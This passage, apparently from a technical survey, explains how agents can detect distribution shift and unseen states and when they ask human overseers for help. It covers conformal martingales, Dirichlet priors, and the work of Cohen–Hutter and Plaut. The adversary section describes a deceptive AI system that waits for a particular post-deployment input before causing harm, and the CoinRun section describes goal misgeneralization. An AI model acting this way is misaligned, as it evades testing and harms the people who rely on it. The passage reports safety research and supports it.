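A conformal test martingale is a test of this kind. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews the method, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it as a way to monitor learning algorithms after deployment. After each visit, the tester takes three steps:

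1. Give every visit so far a score $\alpha_i$ for how strange it looks. The score could be the rarity of its label or the distance from its nearest neighbour.
2. Find the share of visits that look stranger than the latest one, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value, $$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i > \alpha_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n},$$ where $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
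3. Multiply the capital by $f(p_n)$, where $f$ is a function, chosen before the visit, that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.

If the visits are exchangeable, the latest one is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the score or distribution. Every such bet is fair, so Ville's inequality applies.

The tester has to bet on the p-values, not the states. A bet on states would have to be fair under every fixed distribution, including one in which the next state is almost certain to be a crowded lobby. The tester therefore couldn't gain anything from seeing a crowded lobby, and the same is true of every other state. Vovk and *Betting on Moments* (2026) both point out that the capital in such a test would never change.

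Suppose the scores for the night shift come from an older record, and only 10 of the 1,000 visits used for comparison had labels as rare as "corridor, lights off". The first dark corridor then has a p-value of at most 11/1,001, or 1.1%. A standard bet on small p-values, $f(p) = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$, multiplies the capital by about 7 when $p$ is 0.5% and by about 0.7 when $p$ is 50%. If one visit in every five is to a dark corridor, the capital would typically triple every five visits at first and pass 100 after about 25 visits.

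This test doesn't distinguish a shift from dependence either. *Conformal testing* (2021) presents bets designed to detect Markov chains, in which each observation depends on the one before it. A robot in an unchanging building could set off an alarm because lobbies tend to follow corridors.

### How the tests performed

Vovk reports results for 9,298 handwritten digits from the standard USPS collection. The score compared each digit's distance from the nearest example with the same label to its distance from the nearest example with a different label. The capital ended at $4.71 \times 10^{18}$, and Vovk judges that anyone using a digit classifier should certainly have retrained it after about the 2,400th digit. When he shuffled the digits, which makes them exchangeable, the capital ended at 0.0142.

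A second example, using 740 absences at a courier company in Brazil, was less clear. The capital ended at 100.5, with no sign of a change before about the 650th absence. Other settings raised the final capital to more than 3,400, but the 1% guarantee applies only to settings chosen in advance, so an owner can't try several and report the best result.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) measured how long the test takes to react to a sudden change in *Retrain or not retrain*. They trained programs to predict the quality of white wines, ran the test on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. The table shows how many red wines it took for the capital to reach 100, across 1,000 simulations.

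| What the score measures | Median delay | Middle half of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest training wine | 29 | 26–32 |
| Prediction error, neural network | 55 | 44–72 |
| Prediction error, random forest | 70 | 56–87 |
| Size of error only, neural network | 88 | 62–143 |
| Prediction error, support vector regression | 156 | 100–294 |
| Size of error only, support vector regression | 720 | 300 to no alarm |

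The distance score was the fastest and is the closest to an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, because it ignores how good the predictions are. A score based on errors stays low if the program predicts well on red wines. Vovk and colleagues consider this an advantage for deciding when to retrain, since a program that still predicts well doesn't need retraining.

In some runs, the evidence of a change stopped growing partway through the red wines, because by then they made up so much of the comparison group that another one no longer looked unusual. An owner who overlooked the first weeks of the night shift could miss the change for the same reason.

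The capital also shrinks while the distribution stays the same. After the shuffled digits, it would have to grow about 7,000-fold to reach 100. Two older procedures deal with this. CUSUM compares the capital with its lowest earlier value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in effect adds a new unit of capital at every step. Their guarantee is weaker because they will eventually raise false alarms, but with a threshold of $c$, the first takes at least $c$ observations on average. In the wine simulations, Vovk and colleagues gave CUSUM a threshold of 10,000 and Shiryaev–Roberts a threshold of 1,000,000. CUSUM took about as long to raise an alarm as the simple test did with its threshold of 100, and Shiryaev–Roberts was slightly faster. Since CUSUM took about as long with a threshold 100 times higher, the capital had probably fallen to around 0.01 before the red wines began to raise it.

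*WATCH* (2025) proposes a weighted version of the test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs instead of raising an alarm. When an alarm does occur, the method is meant to identify whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed or the inputs have moved outside the range of the earlier data. Only the second suggests that the robot is meeting unfamiliar states, so an owner would respond differently to each.

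### How far an old estimate extends

A test can show that something has changed, but it doesn't measure how often the robot will now meet states missing from its record. To estimate that, the owner needs an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one.

Let $p_j$ be the old probability of state $j$ and $q_j$ the new one. Let $U$ be the set of states absent from the record, so that the missing mass is $M = \sum_{j \in U} p_j$. If no state has become more than $C$ times as likely as before, then

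$$\sum_{j \in U} q_j \;\leq\; \sum_{j \in U} C p_j \;=\; CM.$$

With a missing mass of 1.1% and $C = 5$, unseen states now have a total probability of at most 5.5%. If the missing mass is instead 1.8%, the top of the credible interval found earlier, the limit is 9%. The assumption gives no tighter limit, because every unseen state could be exactly five times as likely under the new distribution.

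Without a finite $C$, there is no limit. A state that had probability zero before, perhaps because it results from building work that has just begun, contributed nothing to the missing mass but could now account for every visit.

Even a finite $C$ may be too large to help. The night shift makes dark corridors 200 times as likely, and $200 \times 1.1\%$ is more than 100%. An alternative is to use an average of the ratios instead of the largest one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

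$$\sum_{j \in U} q_j \;\leq\; \sqrt{M \sum_j \frac{q_j^2}{p_j}}.$$

If the night shift raises the share of dark corridors and scales everything else down equally, this gives a limit of 67%. The true figure is about 0.9%, since the unseen states became slightly less likely along with the rest. Both limits are very cautious because they allow for the increase having fallen on the unseen states.

The owner can't get $C$ from the old record, because it contains no information about the new distribution. Later visits reveal the ratios only for states that turn up, so the owner has to justify $C$ from knowledge of what caused the change.

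### When the new distribution is unrelated to the old one

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses a much more drastic change. The agent sorts its experiences into $N$ abstract states, which correspond to the robot's labels. The training and test distributions over these states are each drawn at random from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all distributions as equally likely. The proof treats the two draws as independent.

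Under a flat Dirichlet distribution, the probability $p$ of any one state has density $(N-1)(1-p)^{N-2}$. The chance that $T$ independent training visits all miss that state is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (N-1)(1-p)^{N-2}(1-p)^T \, dp = \frac{N-1}{T+N-1}.$$

This is also the expected share of states that the agent doesn't know after training. The test distribution is independent of the training record and favours no state in advance, so the expected probability of meeting an unknown state in the test is the same.

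With 60 states and 1,000 training visits, this comes to 5.6%. If the test distribution were the same as the training distribution, it would be

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{(T+N)(T+N-1)},$$

or about 0.32%. Making the distributions independent raises the risk nearly 18-fold, because a state that was rare in training is no longer likely to be rare in the test.

This analysis depends only on the share of states that are known. A robot that knows 50 of 60 states should expect unknown ones on a sixth of its test visits, whether it learned the 50 in 1,000 visits or in a million. Under the $C$-times limit, by contrast, a million visits without a new state would be very reassuring, because the missing mass would have to be tiny.

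The result also depends on the list being finite. As $N$ grows with $T$ fixed, the expected share of unknown states approaches 100%. The same happens with separate Dirichlet processes. A hierarchical Dirichlet process gives a less extreme answer, such as the 5% chance that the robot meets an entirely new state on its first visit to a sixth floor.

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent generalises better with fewer abstract states, as long as it can still represent good behaviour. They illustrate this with a game in which an agent searches a grid and learns only whether each step took it closer to the goal ("warm") or further away ("cold"). They built a table of the best action for each recent history that could arise when the agent starts within three steps of the goal, then tested it with the agent starting 50 steps away. Histories of four steps worked best. Shorter histories held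 too little information, while longer ones often had no entry in the table, so the agent had to act at random. For the robot, finer labels can therefore make unseen states much more common after a shift, even if the extra detail was useful before it.

### Gradual drift

Buildings and their users often change slowly, and slow changes are hard to detect. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance of a new state is $q$, an owner who bets on the right value of $q$ increases the logarithm of the capital on each visit by an average of

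$$q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the capital would reach 100 in about 110 visits if $q$ jumped to 5%, and in about 1,200 visits if $q$ rose to 2%.

Refitting the Dirichlet process as the record grows doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance of a new state stays at 2% for the robot's next 1,000 visits because the building keeps changing. The robot finds 20 new states instead of the seven or eight that the prior predicts. The record now has 70 states in 2,000 visits, and the best-fitting $\theta$ rises to about 14, but the predicted chance of a new state on the next visit is only 14/2,014, or 0.7%. Refitting raises the estimate of how varied the building is, but the model still assumes that new states become rarer with every visit.

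### When the agent changes its own behaviour

The states the robot encounters also depend on what it does. If its software learns a new route, the distribution of states changes even though the building stays the same. This counts as distribution shift because the robot's behaviour is part of the process that generates its inputs.

In this case, the owner can sometimes calculate $C$. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability of a path through the building is a product of the policy's probabilities and the building's own, such as the chance that a lift arrives. The building's part is the same under both policies and cancels. For a trip of $h$ steps from a fixed starting point,

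$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{path})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{path})} = \prod_{t=1}^{h} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;\leq\; c^h,$$

if the new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ makes no action more than $c$ times as likely as the old one did in the same state. We can therefore use $C = c^h$. With $c = 1.5$ and trips of five steps, $C$ is 7.6, and a missing mass of 1.1% can grow to at most 8.4%. With ten steps the limit is 63%, and with twelve it exceeds 100%. Small changes in behaviour can add up over a long trip. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never took, no finite $C$ exists.

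Mustakim and Lehnert consider an agent that acts almost optimally in every history it met in training and arbitrarily in all others. Apart from the small errors in familiar histories, the reward it loses is at most proportional to how often it reaches unfamiliar ones. The same limit holds if we instead count how often an optimal agent would reach them, so the loss is small if either agent rarely reaches unfamiliar histories.

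They also show how a policy can keep part of the environment out of a record. In one example, an endless corridor has a reward at its left end. An agent that always moves right never receives the reward, so a model fitted to its visits could treat the whole corridor as a single state. If the model then forecast a low chance of a new state, the forecast would be correct as long as the agent kept moving right, but useless once it turned round.

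### An adversary

An adversary can choose inputs to make the robot fail. A high share of known states doesn't protect against this, because one unseen state that the robot handles badly is enough. The adversary can also present familiar states in a harmful order, or introduce unfamiliar ones too slowly for a test to detect the change.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises this problem for estimates of the probability that an AI system will do something catastrophic. Its proposed methods estimate that probability for a fixed distribution of inputs, even when the behaviour is too rare to appear in any sample. The paper warns that these estimates may have very little bearing on what happens in practice, because users may search for inputs that cause harm and put more resources into the search than the developers did.

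One idea it considers is adding noise to the training distribution so that every input has some chance of appearing. Under the $C$-times limit, this achieves little by itself. If 1% of the robot's training visits used labels picked uniformly at random from all 200, every label would have a probability of at least 1/20,000. An adversary could then make a label at most 20,000 times as likely, so $C$ would be finite, but the limit would be useful only once the missing mass had fallen below 0.005%.

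Testers could also treat their search for harmful inputs as a distribution and estimate the chance that the search would eventually succeed. This is more realistic, but it depends on the testers searching in the right places. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive AI system that expects to receive a particular input after deployment and waits for it before causing harm. If the testers don't know about that input, or can't produce it, their distribution may give it almost no probability.

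### Priors that allow change

A prior can allow for drift by giving up exchangeability. A distance-dependent urn does this by making old visits count for less. In a simple version, a visit made $a$ visits ago has a weight of $e^{-a/500}$ instead of 1. The robot's 1,000 visits then have a total weight of about 432. Fitting $\theta$ to the 50 distinct states in the same way as before gives about 8.5, and the forecast is

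$$\frac{8.5}{8.5 + 432} \approx 1.9\%.$$

As the record grows, the total weight levels off at about 500, so the forecast settles at about 1.7% instead of falling towards zero. An owner who uses this urn expects the building to keep producing new states indefinitely.

The urn also adapts faster to the night shift. After 1,000 night visits, 200 of them to dark corridors, it gives dark corridors a probability of about 17%. The ordinary Dirichlet process gives them 10%, and their true share is 20%. The drawback is that old visits lose weight even when they are still relevant. A state visited once, 1,000 visits ago, has a weight of only 0.14, although the window cleaners who come twice a year may be as likely to return as before.

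The dynamic hierarchical Dirichlet process retains old conditions instead of letting them fade evenly. Chatzis and Kosmopoulos (2014), in *A Non-Stationary Infinite Partially-Observable Markov Decision Process*, use it to extend the infinite POMDP to changing environments. At each time point, a new set of transition probabilities becomes available, and the environment follows either that set or an earlier one. Stick-breaking determines each set's weight. If every break takes a tenth of the remaining stick, the newest set has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. After 50 time points, the original set has a weight of about 0.6%.

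Every distribution draws its states from the same shared pool, so a change can rearrange familiar states without adding new ones, though it does make new states somewhat more likely. On the fifth floor, the chance of a state new to the robot was 1% under the existing distribution and would be 5% under a fresh one. With a 10% chance that a fresh distribution applies, the forecast chance of a new state is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\%$, or 1.4%.

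A prior of this kind can recognise the night shift. Suppose the owner gives a 1% chance to a change tonight. Without a change, a dark corridor has a probability of about 0.1%. After a change, it has a probability of 2%, its share of the pool. One dark corridor raises the probability of a change from 1% to 17%. A second is then much more likely if there has been a change, at $(1 + 5 \times 0.02)/6$ or 18% with $\alpha = 5$, because the first suggests that the fresh distribution favours dark corridors. Seeing the second raises the probability of a change to about 95%. (The calculation assumes that the robot has not simply stayed in the same corridor.)

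Chatzis and Kosmopoulos tested their agent on the game with three doors, where the reward starts to appear in a new place. The agent's total reward was −35.19, compared with −42.07 for the ordinary infinite POMDP, which lacks the time-varying prior, and −40.26 for Medusa, an older method that was given the true number of states. On four problems that did not change, the agent matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary infinite POMDP. For example, it earned 4.64 instead of 4.06 on the game with two doors.

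These results are encouraging but limited. Only one of the five problems involved a change, and Chatzis and Kosmopoulos don't report how much the rewards varied between runs. Like the earlier tests of the infinite POMDP, theirs didn't check whether the new-state probabilities were accurate.

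## What agents do with the estimate

How a robot should use its estimate of the chance of a new state depends on its task. Suppose a robot has left the lift lobby through the left door 200 times and the right door twice, and each door has led to the same corridor every time. With a separate Dirichlet process for each door and $\theta = 1$, the next trip has a 0.5% chance of leading somewhere new through the left door and a 33% chance through the right. A robot mapping the building should take the right door, while one carrying a tray of glasses should probably take the left, or ask someone what might be behind the right.

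### An agent that seeks out the unknown

Mobin and colleagues designed their agent for the mapping job, which is to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions. In its basic form, the agent has no reward other than this learning. It keeps a separate urn for each state-action pair, and after every observation it updates the matching urn's $\theta$ with the shortcut described earlier.

An observer who knows the true probabilities can measure how much the agent still has to learn. For each state and action, the observer calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the true probability of outcome $i$ and $q_i$ is the agent's. The agent has a single probability for all unseen outcomes, so the observer first divides it equally among the outcomes the agent hasn't seen. Suppose an action leads to the lobby 70% of the time, the corridor 20% and the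 stairs 10%. The agent, which has never reached the stairs this way, gives the lobby 60%, the corridor 20% and something new 20%. The stairs are the only unseen outcome, so they receive the full 20%, and the divergence is about 0.056 bits. The sum of the divergences over all states and actions is the missing information.

The agent can't calculate this total because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Instead, it considers each possible outcome of an action and asks how much observing that outcome would change its own model:

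$$\text{PIG}(s,a) = P(\text{new})\, D_{\text{new}} + \sum_i P(i)\, D_i.$$

Here PIG stands for predicted information gain, and $D_i$ is the divergence between the model after observing outcome $i$ and the model now. If $\theta = 0.25$ and an action has led to the lobby on its only try, the agent gives the lobby 80% and something new 20%. A second arrival in the lobby would change these to 89% and 11%, a divergence of 0.04 bits. After 100 arrivals, another would change the model by less than a millionth of a bit. The predicted gain also becomes small for an action with random outcomes once the agent knows their probabilities, so the agent won't keep watching coin tosses.

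The most informative action may be several rooms away, so the agent plans ten steps ahead. It adds up the gains it expects along the way, multiplying each by 0.95 for every step of delay, so a gain three steps away counts for 86% of its size.

In this agent, "new" means new to a particular pair of state and action. In a building with 36 rooms and four possible moves in each, the agent would predict something new with certainty 144 times, once for each empty urn, even if it had already visited every room. That suits an agent learning where each move leads, but as an alarm it would have the same fault as a separate process for each floor.

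### A maze, a chain and an unbounded maze

Mobin and colleagues first tested the agent in a maze of 36 rooms. The agent's four moves were unreliable, and 30 transporters in the walls led to a single room that was hard to leave. In 200 runs of 3,000 steps each, the agent on average reduced the missing information much faster than agents that moved at random, agents that chose the action they had taken least often, and agents that tried to visit all rooms equally. An agent that knew the number of rooms in advance learned faster still. Re-estimating $\theta$ also worked better than fixing it at 0.25, the best constant value for this maze. The agent therefore explored well despite the shortcut's error.

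The second test measured whether good exploration leads to more reward. The agent moves along a chain of five states and has two actions. One gives a reward of 2 in any state, and the other gives 10 in the last state and nothing elsewhere. On 20% of steps, the agent performs the opposite of the action it chose. The agent explored for 120 steps, worked out the best policy from what it had learned and followed it for the remaining 880. Its total reward averaged 3,182 (± 25), compared with 3,158 (± 31) for the best of four earlier methods and 3,658 (± 14) for the optimal policy.

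The new agent's lead of 24 over the best competing method is smaller than either method's margin of error, so it doesn't establish that the new agent is better. Mobin and colleagues also chose 120 steps because that number worked well on this task. Still, performing about as well as the competing methods is a respectable result, because they were given the number of states and the new agent was not.

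The third test used a maze with no boundary and a reward that grew with distance from the start. After exploring for 750 steps, the agent returned to the start and had 250 steps to collect reward. It earned 1,053, against 812 for an agent that explored by choosing its least-used action. The second agent had spent much of its time in a small area between two traps. Mobin and colleagues report no margins of error here and compare only these two methods.

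They mention two weaknesses. Planning takes longer as the agent discovers more states, and the way they divide the new-state probability fixes a balance between finding new outcomes and studying known ones, which may not suit every task. A more serious concern for a real robot is that the calculation does not distinguish safe ways of gaining information from dangerous ones, such as falling down the stairs.

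### What a new state is worth

To account for danger or reward in states it hasn't seen, an agent needs to assign them a value. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a newly found state the average value of the known ones. The infinite POMDP uses a similar average, taken from its prior.

Suppose three known states are worth 9, 5 and 4, so their average is 6. One action always leads to the state worth 5. Another leads there 80% of the time and to a new state 20% of the time. If the agent values new states at the average, the second action is worth $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 6 = 5.2$, and the agent takes it. If the agent values new states at 0, the second action is worth 4 and the agent avoids it, even though the chance of a new state is still 20%.

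Zhu and colleagues build on an optimistic learning method, which keeps an upper limit on the value of each state and acts as if that limit were the true value. The agent corrects an overestimate when it visits the state, but it might never return to a good state that it undervalued. The method therefore needs the value it gives a new state to be an upper limit too. This holds if new states are probably worth no more than the average known state, which Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition. They show that giving new states any smaller fraction of the average could break the upper limit.

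They then limit the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT} + H^4SA + H^2S\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. The first two terms also appear in the limit for the original method, which knows all the states in advance. The third comes from discovering them. Zhu and colleagues call the result comparable to the best existing methods, which is true of its dependence on $T$. But the third term is larger than the first by a factor of $\sqrt{HS/A}$, or about 16 for 50 states, four actions and episodes of 20 steps.

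The average is unsafe when a new state may cause harm that can't be undone. Suppose the new state in the example is the edge of a staircase, with a true value of 0. The homeland condition and the guarantee still hold, because 0 is less than 6. The agent expects 6, so it goes to the edge, falls, and then lowers its estimate. In this model, every episode ends with a return to the start, so the agent loses at most one episode's reward by falling, but a real robot may not get another episode.

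In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) do the opposite for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. During training, they lower the values of states that seem to be missing from the recordings, which they detect by checking whether several models disagree about what happens next. The agent should then stay near familiar states or return to them. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the states flagged as unfamiliar have a lower average value than those in the recordings. They also prove that the learned values never exceed the true ones if the penalty stays below a certain limit, but only by assuming that the agent knows the exact rewards and transitions. When the agent has only the recordings, they can't limit the error for unrecorded states. An agent like this would avoid the staircase if its models disagreed there, but it might also never try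 a safe new shortcut.

### Assuming the worst

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers what might go wrong with each plan, which is a more targeted way to be careful than lowering the value of every new state. It has a prior over models of the world, which it updates as it observes more. It keeps the models with the highest posterior probability, just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed $\beta$. It then judges each plan by its result in whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the best such result.

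Suppose the robot is considering an untried shortcut. Under a model with a posterior probability of 90%, the shortcut has a value of 0.9. Under another with 8%, the robot gets stuck there forever, so the value is 0. The usual corridor has a value of 0.6 under both. An agent that averaged over the models would take the shortcut. So would a pessimist with $\beta = 0.85$, because the first model alone exceeds 85%. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimist must also consider the second model, so it keeps to the corridor.

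Such an agent might never learn anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the two values are 0.9 and 0.6 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it defers 15% of the time. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

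Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs and pays nothing afterwards. Until then, no observation can tell the two worlds apart, so their relative probabilities never change. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the second world among those considered, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or defer. If $w_E$ is the prior probability of the second world,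 the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Nobody has to describe the event to the agent in advance, or even recognise it when it happens. But if $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control would help, because it raises the probability of both the true world and its imaginary twin. The agent also can't tell a disaster from a harmless event that has never happened before, so a high $\beta$ that stops it from starting a fire may also stop it from opening a new cupboard.

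The guarantees require that the agent's models include the true world and that the agent's true rewards stay above some minimum. Cohen and Hutter don't say how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the calculation is impractical except with very simple models. The agent is cautious because something new turns out badly in some of its models. It never calculates the probability of a new state.

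### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut's work on asking for help uses a measure of similarity instead of the posterior. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent whose payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding an irreparable error. These chances multiply, so a low average error is not enough. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from a mentor, who shows it what to do when asked.

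The agent has to transfer what the mentor shows it to other situations. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action there. The assumption, called local generalisation, is that for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \leq L \|x - x'\|.$$

In words, advice given in a similar situation is nearly as safe as advice given in this one.

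This is not enough by itself. Suppose we divide the possible situations into 10,000 sections, and the mentor's action in one section reveals nothing about the next. The agent meets a million situations but asks the mentor about only 1,000 sections, so it can only guess between two actions in the rest. With $L = 1$ and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1, each wrong guess may carry an average risk of only 0.0025%. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

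They avoid this by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their agent follows a standard learning method that makes few mistakes. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the action it intends to take, and asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one. This limits the damage from each mistake.

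The comparison covers the action as well as the state. If the mentor has told the robot to wait at a door and the robot now intends to push it, the earlier advice doesn't count as support for pushing. The robot may therefore ask the mentor about a door it knows well.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The paper gives the example of a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. No agent can safely learn which is which by trying them, but a mentor can show it. The paper proves that the average reward lost relative to the mentor and how often the agent asks for help both fall to zero.

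This comparison is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, which measures the agent against what the mentor would achieve from the agent's current position. An agent that had already made a choice leading to permanently low reward would pass their test. Here the agent and the mentor start from the same place, so the agent's earlier errors count against it.

The improvement can be extremely slow. For avoiding catastrophe, the 2025 limit on the share of steps with a question is proportional to $T^{-1/(2d+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. With two dimensions, this factor is 10% after a million steps. With ten, it is still 53%, and reaching 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. These worst-case figures leave out constants, but they suggest that the guarantee would have little practical use for a robot with a camera.

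The agent also needs a good measure of similarity. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would treat the two as similar and violate the assumption. Plaut acknowledges that perfect distances between situations are unrealistic and says the algorithm is not meant for deployment.

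If a robot's states are labelled and it asks once about each new one, the forecast number of new states is also the expected number of questions. Under the Dirichlet process, this is seven or eight in the next 1,000 visits.

### Experiments with asking

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin. The mentor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. Over 1,000 levels, the first agent asked the mentor what to do next whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold.

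Five measures based on the agent's own action probabilities improved its results, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector for unusual observations. The detector did better with the agent's internal features than with raw images, but even then it only matched an agent that asked for help at random. The random agent probably did well because it often received help before reaching the coin.

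To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two more systems in the changed game to decide when the mentor should take over. Both did much better than every other method. The one that used the images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that used the first agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that those features contained no useful information about the coin, so no detector based on them could have recognised that it had moved.

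Plaut describes a newer version of the experiment in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. One of the two best methods simply asked with a fixed probability at every step. The longer a level lasts, the more likely such an agent is to have asked, and a long level often means the agent has missed the coin. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the request would often come too late.

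Some agents have no mentor but can quit a task. Plaut also reports an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. Merely mentioning that quitting was possible raised the safety score by 0.17. The experiment did not compare these prompts with a general instruction to be careful, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with quitting.

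### When to ask

We can now write down a simple rule for the robot. Let $p$ be the probability that the current state is new, $h$ the average harm if the robot acts alone in a new state, and $c$ the cost of asking. The robot should ask when

$$p\,h > c.$$

Suppose a question takes one minute of an overseer's time and acting alone in a new state does 50 minutes' worth of damage on average. The robot should then ask when $p$ is above 2%. The forecast of 1.1% is too low to justify asking before every visit, but once an input arrives, the robot can use that input's score instead. In the earlier noise example, a reading of 70 decibels had a 35% chance of coming from a new cluster, so the expected harm is 17.5 minutes and the robot should ask. A reading of 40 decibels had a 0.2% chance, so the robot should carry on. If the average damage $h$ were above 91 minutes, the forecast alone would justify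 asking on every visit.

The rule treats all new states as equally harmful and all familiar ones as harmless. A better rule uses the harm expected in each case:

$$p\,h_{\text{new}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{known}} > c.$$

The table applies it to four situations, with each question taking one minute and harm also measured in minutes. For the stairs, the assumed chance of a fall is 0.1% per visit, and the assumed harm from a fall is 5,000 minutes.

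| Situation | Chance that it is new | Harm if new | Harm if familiar | Expected harm | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.2% | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Corridor with a new poster | 99% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Flooded corridor | 99% | 200 | 0 | 198 | Yes |
| Top of the stairs, visited 25 times | 0% | – | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Under the simple rule, with $h = 50$ for every new state, the robot would ask about the poster but not about the stairs. The better rule avoids both errors, but it needs estimates of harm that the robot can't get from the record of states. A robot that can't tell a poster from a flood has to use the average harm for both. The estimates should also include only harm that the overseer could prevent. If the robot already knows how to approach the stairs and sometimes slips anyway, asking won't help.

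### The overseer's time

How much a request burdens the overseer depends on how many others they receive. Trinh and colleagues left this burden out of the agent's reward because it varies so much between applications. They compared methods by how well the agent did at each rate of asking.

Suppose one overseer looks after ten robots that together make 10,000 visits a day, 110 of them to new states. A detector catches 90% of the new states and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. That produces 99 useful requests for help and about 495 false alarms, which would take almost ten hours to answer at a minute each. In an eight-hour day, the overseer can answer about 81% of the requests, which covers about 80 new states.

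A less sensitive detector could do better. If it caught 80% of new states and wrongly flagged 2% of familiar ones, it would produce 88 useful requests and about 198 false alarms. The overseer could answer them all in under five hours.

Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback, until help arrives. Requests that the overseer can't answer would then cause delays instead of accidents. If the robots carry on without waiting and the overseer is fully occupied, each extra request displaces another. With the first detector, one request in six concerns a new state, so a displaced request leaves an average of about 8.3 minutes of harm unprevented. A robot following the simple rule should weigh that harm against the harm its own question might prevent, so it should ask only when $p$ is above about 17%, rather than 2%.
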